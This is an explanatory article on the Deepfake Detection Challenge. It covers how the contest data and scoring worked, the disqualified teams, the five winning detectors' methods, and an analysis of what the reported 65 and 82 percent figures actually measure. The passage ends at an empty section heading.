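# The winning models of the Deepfake Detection Challenge and their performance on unseen video

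## What entrants had to do and how they were scored

The Deepfake Detection Challenge was a public contest to build software that recognises deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. Facebook ran it with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the non-profit Partnership on AI and a group of universities. Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, hosted it from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020. The prizes totalled $1 million, with half going to first place according to Packt's *Introducing the competition*. On 12 June 2020 Facebook named Selim Seferbekov as the winner. Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that his detector scored 65.18 percent on 10,000 hidden videos, and that the best entry on a separate hidden set of 4,000 scored 82.56 percent.

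The two figures come from different entries. Seferbekov's model scored 65.18 percent, but it ranked fourth on the 4,000 videos, and the 82.56 percent belongs to another entrant's model. Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge*, which identifies him as a machine learning engineer at Mapbox, mistakenly credits his model with both figures. Facebook AI called both figures "accuracy", but its *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), a page dated thirteen days later, lists them as "average precision", a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real videos. So 65.18 percent is probably not the share of videos that the detector got right. Neither measure decided the prizes.

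### Making a face swap

Most of the contest's fakes came from a face-swap autoencoder, the technique behind the first deepfakes of autumn 2017. In an autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from that list. Training penalises differences between the rebuilt picture and the original. In the early version that Afchar, Nozick and colleagues described in *MesoNet* (2018), the encoder reduces a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels from 12,288 values to 1,024, and the decoder turns those back into 12,288.

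To swap two people, A and B, one trains two autoencoders, one on pictures of A and one on pictures of B, with a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder is trained on both faces, it tends to keep what varies between pictures of either person, such as lighting, head position and expression. Each decoder learns the permanent features of its person's face. After training, passing a frame of A through the shared encoder and then B's decoder produces B's face with A's pose and expression. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, write this as D_s(E(x_t)), where x_t is the frame that receives the new face, E is the shared encoder and D_s is the decoder for the person whose face is inserted.

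The bottleneck leaves the decoder few numbers to work from, so it loses fine detail and the face comes out slightly blurred. Widening the bottleneck sharpens the face, but Afchar and colleagues note that A's own features then start to show and the result resembles A again. The new face also has to go back into the frame. In the organisers' paper, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues explain that they blended only a thin band around the edge of the face, because blending all of it tended to produce an average of the two people.

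Each pair of people needed its own face-swapping model, which took about a day to train on one graphics processor (GPU). The organisers began with 857 people for the training set, which made more than 360,000 possible pairs. Training them all would have taken almost 1,000 GPU-years, so they trained 6,683 pairs across all their data, matching people who looked alike because those swaps came out better. For a smaller trial release of about 5,000 clips in October 2019, they had matched 66 people by traits such as skin tone, facial hair and glasses (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019, *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*).

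Four other methods produced the rest. The morphable mask warps the pixels of one face to fit the eyes, nose and mouth positions of another. Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN and StyleGAN use generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The organisers counted morphable mask clips as fake, although the method swaps faces without a deep network and so strictly falls outside their own definition of a deepfake. They also replaced the voice in some clips, but for scoring they counted a clip as real if only the voice had been changed.

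### The three bodies of data

Dolhansky and colleagues divided the people they had filmed so that nobody in the training data appeared in the test clips. All clips were ten seconds long.

| | Clips | People | Fake | Methods behind the fakes | Clips altered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 119,154 | 486 | about 84% | autoencoder, morphable mask, Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN | none |
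| Public test set | 4,000 | 214, all new | 50% | the same four, plus StyleGAN | about 79% |
| Black-box set | 10,000 | 260 new people in the contest-made half | 50% | the training set's four in the contest-made half; whatever people had used in the internet half | about 79% |

Entrants could download the training set, which was more than 470 gigabytes. Each clip was labeled real or fake, and each fake came with the name of the original video. Entrants never saw the public test set, which Kaggle used to rank entries on its public leaderboard during the contest. *Video Face Manipulation Detection Through Ensemble of CNNs* (2020), by a team that finished in the top 3 percent on that leaderboard, reports that participants knew the test set's rough size but not where its videos came from or which techniques were used to make the fakes.

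The alterations were meant to imitate what happens to video online, or what a forger might do to fool a detector. About 70 percent of test clips got a transformation such as blur, noise, rotation, a lower resolution or a different frame rate. About 30 percent got a "distractor" laid over the picture, such as drifting text, shapes or other faces from the data set. A clip could have both, and if the organisers assigned the two independently, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of clips would be unaltered, which agrees with the 79 percent the table gives for altered clips. Entrants who wanted their detectors to handle these alterations had to alter the training clips themselves, without knowing which alterations the test used.

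The black-box set decided the final ranking. Half of it, 5,000 clips, came from the same filmed actors' project as the training data, and the other half was real and fake videos from the internet. Facebook AI also included makeup tutorials, paintings and other things likely to confuse a detector. In the contest-made half, the people and some of the alterations were new. The new alterations were conversion to grayscale and two social-media filters that put a dog's face or a crown of flowers on the speaker. That half used no new methods of making fakes, and it used one fewer than the public test set because the organisers left out StyleGAN. Facebook AI wrote that detectors had to handle "new or unfamiliar techniques for creating deepfakes", but only the internet half could have tested that.

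The organisers overlaid the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on some clips, all of them unmanipulated, to catch detectors that had learned to associate the logos with fakes.

### Log loss

For each clip a detector had to return a probability that the clip was fake. The contest scored these with log loss, which Kaggle's pages, copied by the GitHub user sazio (2020), define with the natural logarithm:

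log loss = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ ln(pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of clips, pᵢ is the detector's stated probability that clip i is fake, and yᵢ is 1 if the clip is fake and 0 if it is real. One of the two terms is zero for each clip, so the score is the average, over all clips, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

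A detector that outputs 0.5 for every clip scores −ln(0.5) = 0.693, regardless of which clips are fake. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.223. Giving the wrong label a probability of 0.99 leaves 0.01 for the correct one, so the penalty is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, roughly the same as for twenty clips labeled correctly at 0.8.

Log loss differs from accuracy (the share of clips on the right side of a cut-off, usually 0.5) because it penalizes misplaced confidence. A detector that classifies 80 of 100 clips correctly has a log loss of 0.50 if it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8 each time. If it gives 0.99 each time, its accuracy is still 80 percent but its log loss is 0.93, worse than that of a detector that answers 0.5 for every clip. A good score therefore depends on calibration, how well the stated probabilities match actual frequencies, as well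 as on sorting the clips correctly.

The training data made calibration harder because about 84 percent of the training clips were fake, compared with half of the test clips. A detector that had learned only that proportion and answered 0.84 for every clip would score 1.00 on a balanced test. In *DeepFake Detection Challenge*, an account of their own entry, Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz say they dealt with the imbalance by keeping one fake for each real video.

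### Running the entries

Entrants submitted code, which the hosts ran on the hidden videos. On Kaggle, each submission had nine hours to process the public test set, with no internet access and at most one gigabyte of outside data, including any networks already trained on other images. Each team could submit twice a day. Submissions that crashed counted toward this limit, and Kaggle did not reveal what had gone wrong because error messages could have leaked information about the hidden videos.

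At the deadline each team chose two entries, and Kaggle gave the code to Facebook to run on the black-box set. The limit for all 10,000 clips was 90 hours on a single V100, a data-centre GPU. That allowed 32 seconds a clip, compared with eight under Kaggle's limit, and most entries needed under four. Facebook's own researchers also entered, though they were not eligible for prizes, and their final submission was left off the leaderboard because of run-time problems on the black-box set.

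Facebook AI counted 2,114 "participants", who submitted 35,109 models. These were teams; Albumentations' *Deepfake Detection Challenge* lists 2,904 competitors in 2,114 teams. The organisers, Dolhansky and colleagues, report that 60 percent of the submissions scored on the black-box set had a log loss of 0.69 or lower, so about 40 percent did worse than a constant answer of 0.5 would have done. Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz report that only about 40 percent beat chance. Both could be true if a fifth of submissions scored almost exactly the same as the constant answer, since the organisers' count includes ties and they describe many submissions as simply random. Otherwise, one of the two accounts has reversed the figure. The organisers' version is safer because they had the scores.

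### The final ranking and the removed teams

Seferbekov won with a log loss of 0.42798. The team \WM/ came second with 0.42842, followed by NtechLab (0.43452), Eighteen years old (0.43476) and The Medics (0.43711). The teams in second to fifth place had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard.

The top five scores were very close. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*, argue that removing a few fakes or blurring the clips slightly more could have changed the order of the top five, and the scores support this. First and second place differ by 0.00044 per clip, or 4.4 summed over 10,000 clips. One wrong answer at 0.99 confidence adds 4.6 to an entrant's total, so a single clip could have decided who came first. About twenty such clips separate first place from fifth. The order within the top five is therefore weak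 evidence of which detector was better.

At least one entrant had reached a lower score than Seferbekov's on the black-box set. Two teams led the preliminary standings, but Facebook removed both from the prizes, saying they had used outside data that the rules did not allow. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* describes what happened to the team that had been first, All Faces Are Real.

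Teams could use outside data if it was free for every participant to use and they posted it on the contest forum before the deadline. All Faces Are Real had built a set of face images from YouTube videos under a CC-BY licence, which allows commercial reuse, and from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits. According to the team, Facebook and Kaggle accepted that it had met both conditions but found that it had broken another rule, on the documentation that winners must supply. They asked for permission from the individuals in the images, but the team had none and no way to find out who the people were. Facebook also thought that some of the material "clearly appears to infringe third party rights", but the team could not tell which material it meant.

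Facebook's position has some merit. A CC-BY licence gives the copyright holder's permission, but the person on camera may never have agreed to anything. For its own data, Facebook had paid actors and obtained their consent, partly to spare researchers legal restrictions later, according to Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019). Prize winners also had to release their work as open source, so any doubt about rights would have extended to the released work. However, half of Facebook's black-box set also came from the internet, although Facebook used those clips only for scoring and planned to release only the half made for the contest.

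The complaint about notice is harder to answer, because entrants had asked about the rules on outside data while the contest was running. Seferbekov asked how the organisers would check that outside data complied, and his question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. All Faces Are Real asked why Kaggle had never made clear that outside data also had to satisfy the stricter rules for winners. Gábor Fodor, one of Kaggle's top-ranked competitors, called the outcome a "semi-disqualification", which fits the final leaderboard, where the team is still seventh with 0.445315. Facebook scored two entries per team, however, so that score may belong to the team's other entry.

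DrivenData's *Hateful Memes* rules, for another Facebook contest in 2020, put the condition in the section on external data itself. Top entrants would have to certify in writing that they had permission to use all of that data.

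## How the winning detectors turned a video into a score

Seferbekov's detector treated a clip as a set of still pictures. It cut the faces out of 32 frames, gave each face a probability of being fake, and merged those probabilities into one number for the clip. In his published code and notes, *DeepFake Detection (DFDC) Solution by @selimsef*, he says that more complex approaches did worse on the public leaderboard. The other four prize-winning teams also found faces, classified them and averaged the results, though three of them included networks that process several frames together.

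### Finding and cropping the faces

A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so 32 frames is roughly one in nine. Seferbekov found the faces with MTCNN, a detector that passes candidate regions through three small networks, each of which rejects more of them. He chose it because of Kaggle's time limit. He thought another detector, S3FD, was more precise, but the available open-source versions had no licence. Before running the detector, he doubled the size of very small videos and shrank large ones to a half or a third of their size.

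Seferbekov then cut out each face with a margin of 30 percent of its size on every side, so a face 200 pixels wide gave a crop 320 pixels wide. A margin keeps the edge where the organisers had blended the new face into the frame. He gives no reason for choosing 30 percent and tried no other value. NtechLab trained its two frame-by-frame models on crops of different sizes.

As the last step before classification, Seferbekov scaled each crop to 380 by 380 pixels. He had started with the network EfficientNet-B4, which takes that size as standard. He later moved to the larger B7, designed for 600 by 600, but did not have enough memory to enlarge the crops. NtechLab used a smaller size, 224 by 192, because most faces in the training data were smaller than that.

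For training, Seferbekov ran face detection only on the real videos and reused the face positions for the fakes made from them. Face detection sometimes failed, so some crops from fake clips contained no altered face but were labelled fake, and his networks trained on these wrong labels.

The Medics, James Howard and Ian Pan, describe themselves as doctors without formal training in programming. To get video of each face, they ran MTCNN on every tenth frame and joined overlapping detections into a track (Howard and Pan, *DFDC*). Each track became a small video of the region through which the face had moved. This also removed many false detections, because a patch of wallpaper that resembles a face in one frame seldom does so for long. The method worked less well when people walked across the picture, because the region grew wide and the face filled little of it. Howard and Pan tried shorter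 tracks to fix this and, to their surprise, scored worse.

### The networks

EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and then slide more filters over the results, so early layers respond to edges and texture and later ones to larger patterns. The family runs from B0 to B7, and each step up increases the number of layers, the number of filters in each layer and the size of the input picture. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) credits this scaling and an efficient type of layer with giving EfficientNets accuracy that other networks need more parameters to reach. Seferbekov dropped all other types of network after seeing how much better EfficientNets did, and NtechLab ranked them above the three other families it tried.

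Both entrants started from a B7 that already recognised everyday objects. Its makers had trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a method called Noisy Student. In this method, a "teacher" network learns from the labelled photographs and predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled collection. A "student" network then learns from both collections while random disturbances make its task harder. *ID-Reveal* (2020), which presents a rival detector, lists these disturbances as altered images and the random switching-off of units and whole layers. The student can then become the teacher for another round. Training on altered images probably helped in a contest where most test clips had been altered.

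Seferbekov trained five B7s with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. Later papers disagree about how many networks he submitted. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* gives five. *ID-Reveal* gives seven, as does *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, for which Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay re-ran all five winning entries. None of the three papers explains its count, but the most likely reason for the difference is that he submitted seven saved versions from five runs. His script saved a copy of the network after every epoch (a full round of training), and he plotted the losses to choose among the copies, so he could easily have kept more than one from the same run.

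\WM/ relied mainly on Xception, a convolutional network from 2017. The team's members, Zhao, Cui and Zhou, first used Xception alone and then built it into WS-DAN, which they call the core of their solution. WS-DAN learns maps of the regions that most affect its output. During training, it uses these maps to make extra versions of each face. One version enlarges an influential region, and another blanks it out, which forces the network to find evidence elsewhere. The team trained one WS-DAN around Xception, which took almost a week on six GPUs, and another around EfficientNet-B3.

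The remaining winners analyzed changes between frames as well as individual images. NtechLab added a 3D convolution, a filter that spans successive frames as well as height and width, to each block of one of its three B7s. This model read seven frames, a fifteenth of a second apart, and did slightly better than similar frame-by-frame models. The team Eighteen years old combined five kinds of image network with SlowFast, which processes video at two speeds. The Medics made the most use of timing, training seven 3D networks of four types. Howard and Pan hoped these would detect faults in timing, which might carry over to unfamiliar kinds of deepfake better than pixel patterns do.

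| Team | Face detector | Networks in the final ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | MTCNN | EfficientNet-B7, five or seven copies |
| \WM/ | RetinaFace | two Xception, one EfficientNet-B3 |
| NtechLab | DSFD | three EfficientNet-B7, one of them reading seven frames at a time |
| Eighteen years old | RetinaFace | EfficientNet-B0, B1 and B3, ResNet-34, Xception, SlowFast |
| The Medics | MTCNN | seven 3D networks, one SE-ResNeXt50 |

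Not all of the five winning teams used EfficientNet, and only two used its B7 version, although Facebook AI announced that all had used EfficientNet and most had chosen B7. \WM/ used it for just one of its three networks, a B3. The Medics tried EfficientNets but settled on SE-ResNeXt50 as their only network for still images. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021), a survey, is more accurate in counting EfficientNet as the main network in three of the five entries. Accounts of The Medics' entry also differ. Dolhansky and colleagues describe seven networks, three of them 3D, but the team's own list is better evidence.

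The Medics' 3D networks seem to have responded to something different from the other winners' models. When Trabelsi and colleagues compared the winners' mistakes on the 5,000 contest-made clips, The Medics' errors overlapped with those of any other winner by 22 to 27 percent, while the overlap among the other four was 41 to 53 percent.

### Training on damaged and blended faces

The training clips were clean, unlike most of the test clips. A network trained only on clean faces can misjudge altered ones, because compression and blur may erase the traces of a fake, and noise may look like such a trace. Memorisation was also a risk, because the training clips showed only 486 people. NtechLab's first models began to overfit within two or three epochs, meaning that their loss on held-out clips rose as training continued.

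The usual remedy is augmentation, which means randomly altering the training pictures so that the network doesn't keep training on identical ones. Seferbekov compressed half of his crops, changed the brightness or colour of 70 percent, and shifted, resized or slightly rotated half. He added noise to 10 percent and blur to 5 percent. He also converted 20 percent to grayscale, which prepared his networks for the grayscale clips in the black-box set.

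Dolhansky and colleagues measured the average log loss under each alteration. Flips, blur and rotation were among the easiest, they suggest, because entrants commonly use them as augmentations. That cannot be the whole explanation, since noise is also a common augmentation and was among the hardest. Oddly, the flower crown, a social-media filter that covers part of the forehead, was the hardest overlay, while the dog filter, which hides the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones.

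NtechLab inferred from the organisers' paper on the trial release that the test alterations might be a lower frame rate, a quarter of the resolution and heavier compression. Re-compressing whole videos during training would have taken far too long, so the team saved 50-frame clips of the area around each face and re-encoded those during training. Each re-encoding used random settings, from 15 to 30 frames a second and from a quarter of the original size to full size.

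Several winners also hid parts of the face during training. Seferbekov located the facial features in each crop, mapped where each fake differed from its original, and blanked out pieces of the face, including some of the telltale flaws. Hiding the mouth, for example, forces a network that relies on it to use other evidence. WS-DAN also hid part of the face, but used the network's own attention maps to choose the region.

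NtechLab's main weapon against overfitting was to blend real and fake faces, a form of the technique known as mixup. For each fake face the team took the same region of the same frame in the original video and computed

input = (1 − t) × real + t × fake

where t is also the answer that the network should give. At t = 0.3 the picture is 70 percent real and 30 percent fake, and the right output is 0.3. Ordinary mixup blends unrelated pictures. Here the two pictures match except where the swap changed them, so the background stays almost the same whatever t is, and the network can learn little from it.

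NtechLab drew the blending weight t from a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, whose density, 1/(π√(t(1 − t))), is highest near 0 and 1. About 41 percent of draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 13 percent between 0.4 and 0.6, so the training data still included plenty of nearly pure real and fake faces. The team reports that blending helped a lot but gives no figure. However, a network trained on in-between answers tends to give them, which increases log loss when the true answer is always 0 or 1. The team corrected for this afterwards by pushing each prediction away from 0.5.

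Augmentation could also do harm. Howard and Pan at first found that altering the geometry of their clips made it hard for the 3D networks to tell real from fake. Pan's version of cutmix, which pastes a block of one clip into another, eventually worked. They also tried saving the training faces as uncompressed pictures instead of compressed video, expecting the extra detail to help. Saving them this way took almost a week and over 500 gigabytes, and the networks overfitted sooner. Perhaps the compression had removed details that were easy to memorise.

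### From 32 frames to one probability

The obvious way to score a clip is to average its frames. Seferbekov used a different rule for each network's output:

- If at least 13 of the 32 frames score above 0.8, average only those frames.
- Otherwise, if at least 29 frames score below 0.2, average only those.
- Otherwise, average all 32.

A comment in his code gives the first threshold as 11 frames, but the arithmetic requires 13. The rule requires much less evidence to call a clip fake than real. This makes some sense, because a face swap may look wrong in only part of a clip, whereas a real clip should look real throughout.

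Suppose 14 frames score 0.95 and the other 18 score 0.40. The plain average is 0.64, but the rule discards the 18 lower-scoring frames and returns 0.95. If the clip is fake, its log loss falls from 0.45 to 0.05, and if it is real, the loss rises from 1.02 to 3.00. The rule therefore lowers the average loss only if more than about 83 percent of such clips are fake. A single frame can also change the score sharply. With 12 frames at 0.95 and 20 at 0.40, the score is 0.61, and one more frame at 0.95 raises it to 0.95.

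On the public leaderboard, the rule improved the score of a single EfficientNet-B5 from 0.25 to 0.22, so a run of confident frames was usually right on those clips. This may not have been true of the internet half of the black-box set, and the rule would greatly worsen the score of a detector that was confidently wrong about unfamiliar video.

NtechLab gave a frame less weight the closer its score was to 0.5, reasoning that blurred faces and profiles tend to produce such scores. The team does not state its formula, but if the weight were the distance from 0.5, the clip with 14 confident frames would score 0.83, between the plain average and Seferbekov's score.

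The Medics kept the plain average. Howard had once thought that the most fake-looking face should decide the score, but no method more complicated than the mean worked better for them. *ID-Reveal* supports their choice. In its comparison of four frame-by-frame detectors on another data set, averaging 32 frames beat taking the highest score by about 0.04 in AUC (the chance of ranking a random fake above a random real video). With a maximum, one wrongly scored frame can make a real clip look fake. Seferbekov's rule guards against this by requiring 13 high-scoring frames.

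Each team then combined its networks' outputs. Trabelsi and colleagues describe the method as simple weighting in all five cases. The Medics tried training another network to learn the weights for their 3D and still-image models, but it did worse than weighting them equally.

### Sound, frequencies and forensics

None of the five winners used the soundtrack. *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, by Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, describes a detector from IQT Labs that did. The team took 30 frames from the first three seconds of each clip and passed the faces through Xception. They then used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to look for inconsistencies between frames. For the sound, they trained a network to tell speakers apart, then retrained it to spot fakes. They also measured each image's power spectrum, which is how much coarse and fine detail it contains, because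 earlier research had found that real and generated images have different spectra. A small final network combined all three sources.

Every addition improved the public score, and using several frames and adding sound helped most. The entry scored 0.44 on the public test set and 0.56 on the black-box set, where Seferbekov scored 0.428. The gain from sound is a little surprising, because the organisers had swapped voices regardless of whether the face was fake, so an altered voice was no clue to the answer. The team hoped that the sound and picture would not match in a fake, even with the original voice.

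Its result is still weak evidence against using sound, because the entry differed from the winners' in many other ways, including its older image network and its use of only three seconds of video. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias attribute the winners' advantage more to augmentation than to the choice of network. Their training included rotation, noise, compression and brightness changes, much like Seferbekov's, but they did not hide parts of the face or blend real and fake.

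The top entries didn't use classical forensics either. One such method looks for breaks in the faint noise pattern that a camera sensor leaves in every picture, since a pasted face can disrupt it. Facebook AI suggested that these methods may not work for this task, or that few entrants may have tried them. The winners' code doesn't show which explanation is right, but heavy compression and resizing tend to destroy sensor patterns, and the test clips had plenty of both.

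### How much each technique contributed

The top five teams shared techniques such as EfficientNets, augmentation and ensembles, but these don't necessarily explain why they won. Most of the 2,114 teams may have used them too, and nobody has published a count of what the losing teams used. Measuring what a technique adds requires training the same detector with and without it.

*Video Face Manipulation Detection Through Ensemble of CNNs* tested single networks and combinations on data held out from the contest's training set. EfficientNet-B4 had a lower log loss than Xception (0.482 versus 0.490), but Xception had a very slightly better AUC. The difference is much smaller than Seferbekov's remarks would suggest, although he used larger EfficientNets. Adding a second, differently trained B4 lowered the loss to 0.469. The Medics gained far more from combining networks. On the public leaderboard,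 their best single 3D network scored 0.341 and their ensemble scored 0.253.

A recent detection contest offers some indirect support for using ensembles and training on degraded images. Hopf and Timofte (2026), who organised it, report that the top methods combined both techniques with large foundation models, which are networks trained on very broad data for many uses. But entrants copy earlier winners, so a technique's continued use is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

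There are no published figures of this kind from the contest for hiding parts of the face or for blending, the two techniques most distinctive of the winners. Seferbekov also did not report how his averaging rule affected his score on the black-box set, where he beat \WM/ by 0.00044. On the public set, the rule had improved the score of one of his networks by 0.03. If even a fiftieth of that improvement carried over to the final ensemble, he would not have won without the rule.

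## What the fall from 82 to 65 percent measured

The scores of 82.56 and 65.18 percent came from different teams' detectors, so the gap between them does not measure how much either detector's score fell on the black-box set. That would require one detector's scores on both tests.

Seferbekov's public log loss was probably between 0.19 and 0.22. It can't have been lower than the leader's, which was about 0.19, and he reports, under the name selimsef, that he had reached 0.22 with a single network. His log loss roughly doubled to 0.428 on the black-box set. The GitHub user ryanwongsa, who combined three models built on EfficientNet-B6, had a similar increase, from 0.244 on the public set to 0.461 on the black-box set.

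The other prize-winners all climbed, from as low as 37th. None of the three teams ahead of Seferbekov on the public leaderboard won a prize, and the second-placed team dropped to 30th. Facebook AI took the reshuffling as a sign of how important it is to generalize to unforeseen examples. That may be partly right, but the ranks exaggerate the change. All five winners were already in the top 2 percent of the 2,114 teams on the public leaderboard. On the final leaderboard, only 0.024 in log loss separated first place from tenth, so a small difference moved a team several places.

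### What the percentages are

Facebook's announcement now calls the percentages "accuracy", but it seems to have originally used "average precision", the term on the dataset page. Synced quoted that wording two days after the announcement, and Neowin used it too.

Neither name fits, but Seferbekov's log loss gives the number exactly:

exp(−0.42798) = 0.6518

Log loss can be converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities a detector gave to the right answers. For Seferbekov's model, this is 65.18 percent, so a detector that gave the right answer that probability on every clip would have matched his score. The reported 65.18 percent therefore appears to be his model's typical probability for the right answer. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the announcement doesn't mention the conversion, but an unrelated percentage between 50 and 100, given to two decimals, would match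 by chance only about once in 5,000 tries.

The same conversion turns 82.56 percent into a log loss of −ln(0.8256) = 0.1916, which should then be the top score on the public leaderboard. This is about what one would expect, because one member of the second-place team scored 0.199 there without teammates' models, so the top score must have been 0.199 or lower.

Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, told reporters that the first entries were "basically 50 percent accurate", according to Engadget. His remark fits either reading, because a constant answer of 0.5 converts to exactly 50 percent and a coin toss also has an accuracy of 50 percent.

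Trabelsi and colleagues re-ran the detector on the contest-made half of the clips and measured an accuracy of 92.68 percent. If the 65.18 percent for both halves together were also accuracy, the detector's accuracy on the internet half would be 2 × 65.18 − 92.68 = 37.7 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet Dolhansky and colleagues report that the best models had an AUC of 0.734 on the internet clips, against 0.5 for guessing. A detector that ranks clips that well seems unlikely to misjudge 62 percent of them.

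"Average precision" doesn't explain the 65 percent figure either. The best models scored 0.753 on that measure on the internet clips alone, and adding the contest-made clips, which they classified far more reliably, should have raised the score.

Seferbekov's real accuracy can be estimated from another of the organisers' results. At a cut-off low enough to catch 90 percent of the internet fakes, 54 percent of the clips his detector flagged were fake. If half of the internet clips were fake, the detector also flagged 77 percent of the real ones and was right about 57 percent of the time. For the two stricter cut-offs that the organisers report, the same calculation gives between 55 and 67 percent. Averaging these figures with 92.68 gives between 74 and 80 percent for the whole black-box set. Facebook AI's statement that no participant "achieved 70 percent accuracy" is therefore true of the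 converted scores on the final leaderboard, but probably false of accuracy.

Researchers have misread these numbers too. Trabelsi and colleagues equate the log loss of 0.4279 with an accuracy of 82 percent and treat the 65 percent as the accuracy on internet clips alone.

### Where the loss occurred

Almost all of it came from the internet half. Dolhansky and colleagues give each winner's log loss on the two halves separately:

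| Team | Public rank | Whole black-box set | Contest-made half | Internet half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4th | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| \WM/ | 37th | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NtechLab | 6th | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen years old | 10th | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17th | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

(The halves do not average exactly to the overall scores. The organisers may have left a few clips out of the breakdown.)

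Converted into percentages, Seferbekov's scores are 82.0 on the contest-made half and 51.7 on the internet half. His detector did about as well on clips like the training data as it had on the public set, but on internet clips it did only slightly better than answering 0.5 for every clip. The 65 percent is an average of the two scores, so it doesn't describe the detector's performance on either kind of clip.

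New people and new alterations do not seem to have hurt the winners' scores. The Medics' ensemble scored 0.253 on the public set and a better 0.216 on the contest-made half. \WM/ was twenty places below The Medics on the public leaderboard, so it presumably scored worse than 0.253 there, yet it reached 0.179 on the contest-made half. That half may have been easier, but probably not because the organisers had left StyleGAN out of it. StyleGAN produced the worst-looking swaps in the data set, which one would not expect to be hard to detect. \WM/ owed much of its jump from 37th to second to clips of a familiar kind, which is hard to reconcile with Facebook AI's explanation of the reshuffling.

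Seferbekov won because of his score on the internet clips. He was fourth of the five on the contest-made clips, 0.028 behind NtechLab, but 0.043 ahead of it on the internet clips. The order of the five on one half is nearly the reverse of their order on the other. This is mostly a result of picking out five entries with nearly equal totals, since a team that did better on one half must have done worse on the other. The reversal is therefore little evidence of a trade-off between fitting the contest's clips closely and generalizing well. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with models that did well on contest-made clips tending to do well on internet clips too.

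NtechLab's log loss of 0.7039 on the internet half is worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. It could still separate fake clips from real ones. At the middle of the organisers' three cut-offs, 82 percent of the clips it flagged were fake, compared with 76 percent for Seferbekov and less for the other three. Its score suffered because it was overconfident. NtechLab pushed its predictions away from 0.5, which improves the score on familiar clips but worsens it sharply when the detector is wrong. Seferbekov's rule of averaging only the confident frames carried a similar risk.

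Overconfidence probably explains only a small part of the fall, however. If the scores of real and fake clips follow two bell curves of equal width, a perfectly calibrated detector with an AUC of 0.734 would have a log loss of about 0.60. If Seferbekov's AUC was close to that, overconfidence accounts for roughly 0.06 of his log loss of 0.66 on the internet half. The other 0.40 of the gap between his log losses on the two halves would then come from his model being worse at telling fakes from real clips, which adjusting its probabilities could not have fixed.

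### Why the internet clips were harder

The usual explanation is that internet fakes came from methods that the detectors were not trained on. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, quotes Facebook as saying that generalizing to "unseen deepfake generation techniques" was still a hard and open problem.

Dolhansky and colleagues made most of their fakes with autoencoders on the grounds that people usually make public deepfakes that way, with programs such as DeepFaceLab. If they were right about this, most of the internet fakes came from the same family of methods as the training fakes, though some may well have used unfamiliar methods. The details would still vary, and someone who works on one video for days can take more care, repairing flaws that an automatic process leaves in 100,000 clips.

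The footage also differed. The organisers had filmed their actors without professional lighting or makeup, and Schroepfer told reporters that they wanted the kind of video people share on Facebook, shot outdoors and at home. Internet clips can come from films and television, with cuts and captions, and the sites that host them compress them again. The real clips may have lowered accuracy as much as the fakes did, especially the makeup tutorials and paintings that Facebook AI had included. A detector that has learned to treat unusually smooth skin as a sign of a swap might flag a real face in heavy makeup, regardless of how deepfakes are made.

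Seferbekov's detector flagged about 77 percent of real internet clips at the cut-off that caught 90 percent of the fakes. This false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the detector scored many real clips as likely fakes, or scored some fakes as so likely to be real that the cut-off had to be very low to include them.

Alterations to the clips are a weaker explanation for the drop. Dolhansky and colleagues found that pasted-in faces and noise were among the hardest alterations, and a detector that scores whatever faces it finds may score a pasted-in one by mistake. But the public test clips already had both. The flower crown was new, but it also appeared in the contest-made half, where the winners' scores held up. Alterations may do more damage to internet video that has already lost detail to compression, though the published scores can't show this.

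To separate these causes, the organisers would have needed to change one thing at a time, for instance by applying their own face-swapping methods to internet footage or new methods to their own footage. The use of StyleGAN in the public test set came closest to the second, but its fakes were conspicuously bad, so it was a poor test of whether detectors could handle new methods. Kahn suggested that there were "subtle differences" between Facebook's videos and genuine deepfakes, which is vague, but the evidence doesn't support anything much more specific.

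### How people read the result in June 2020

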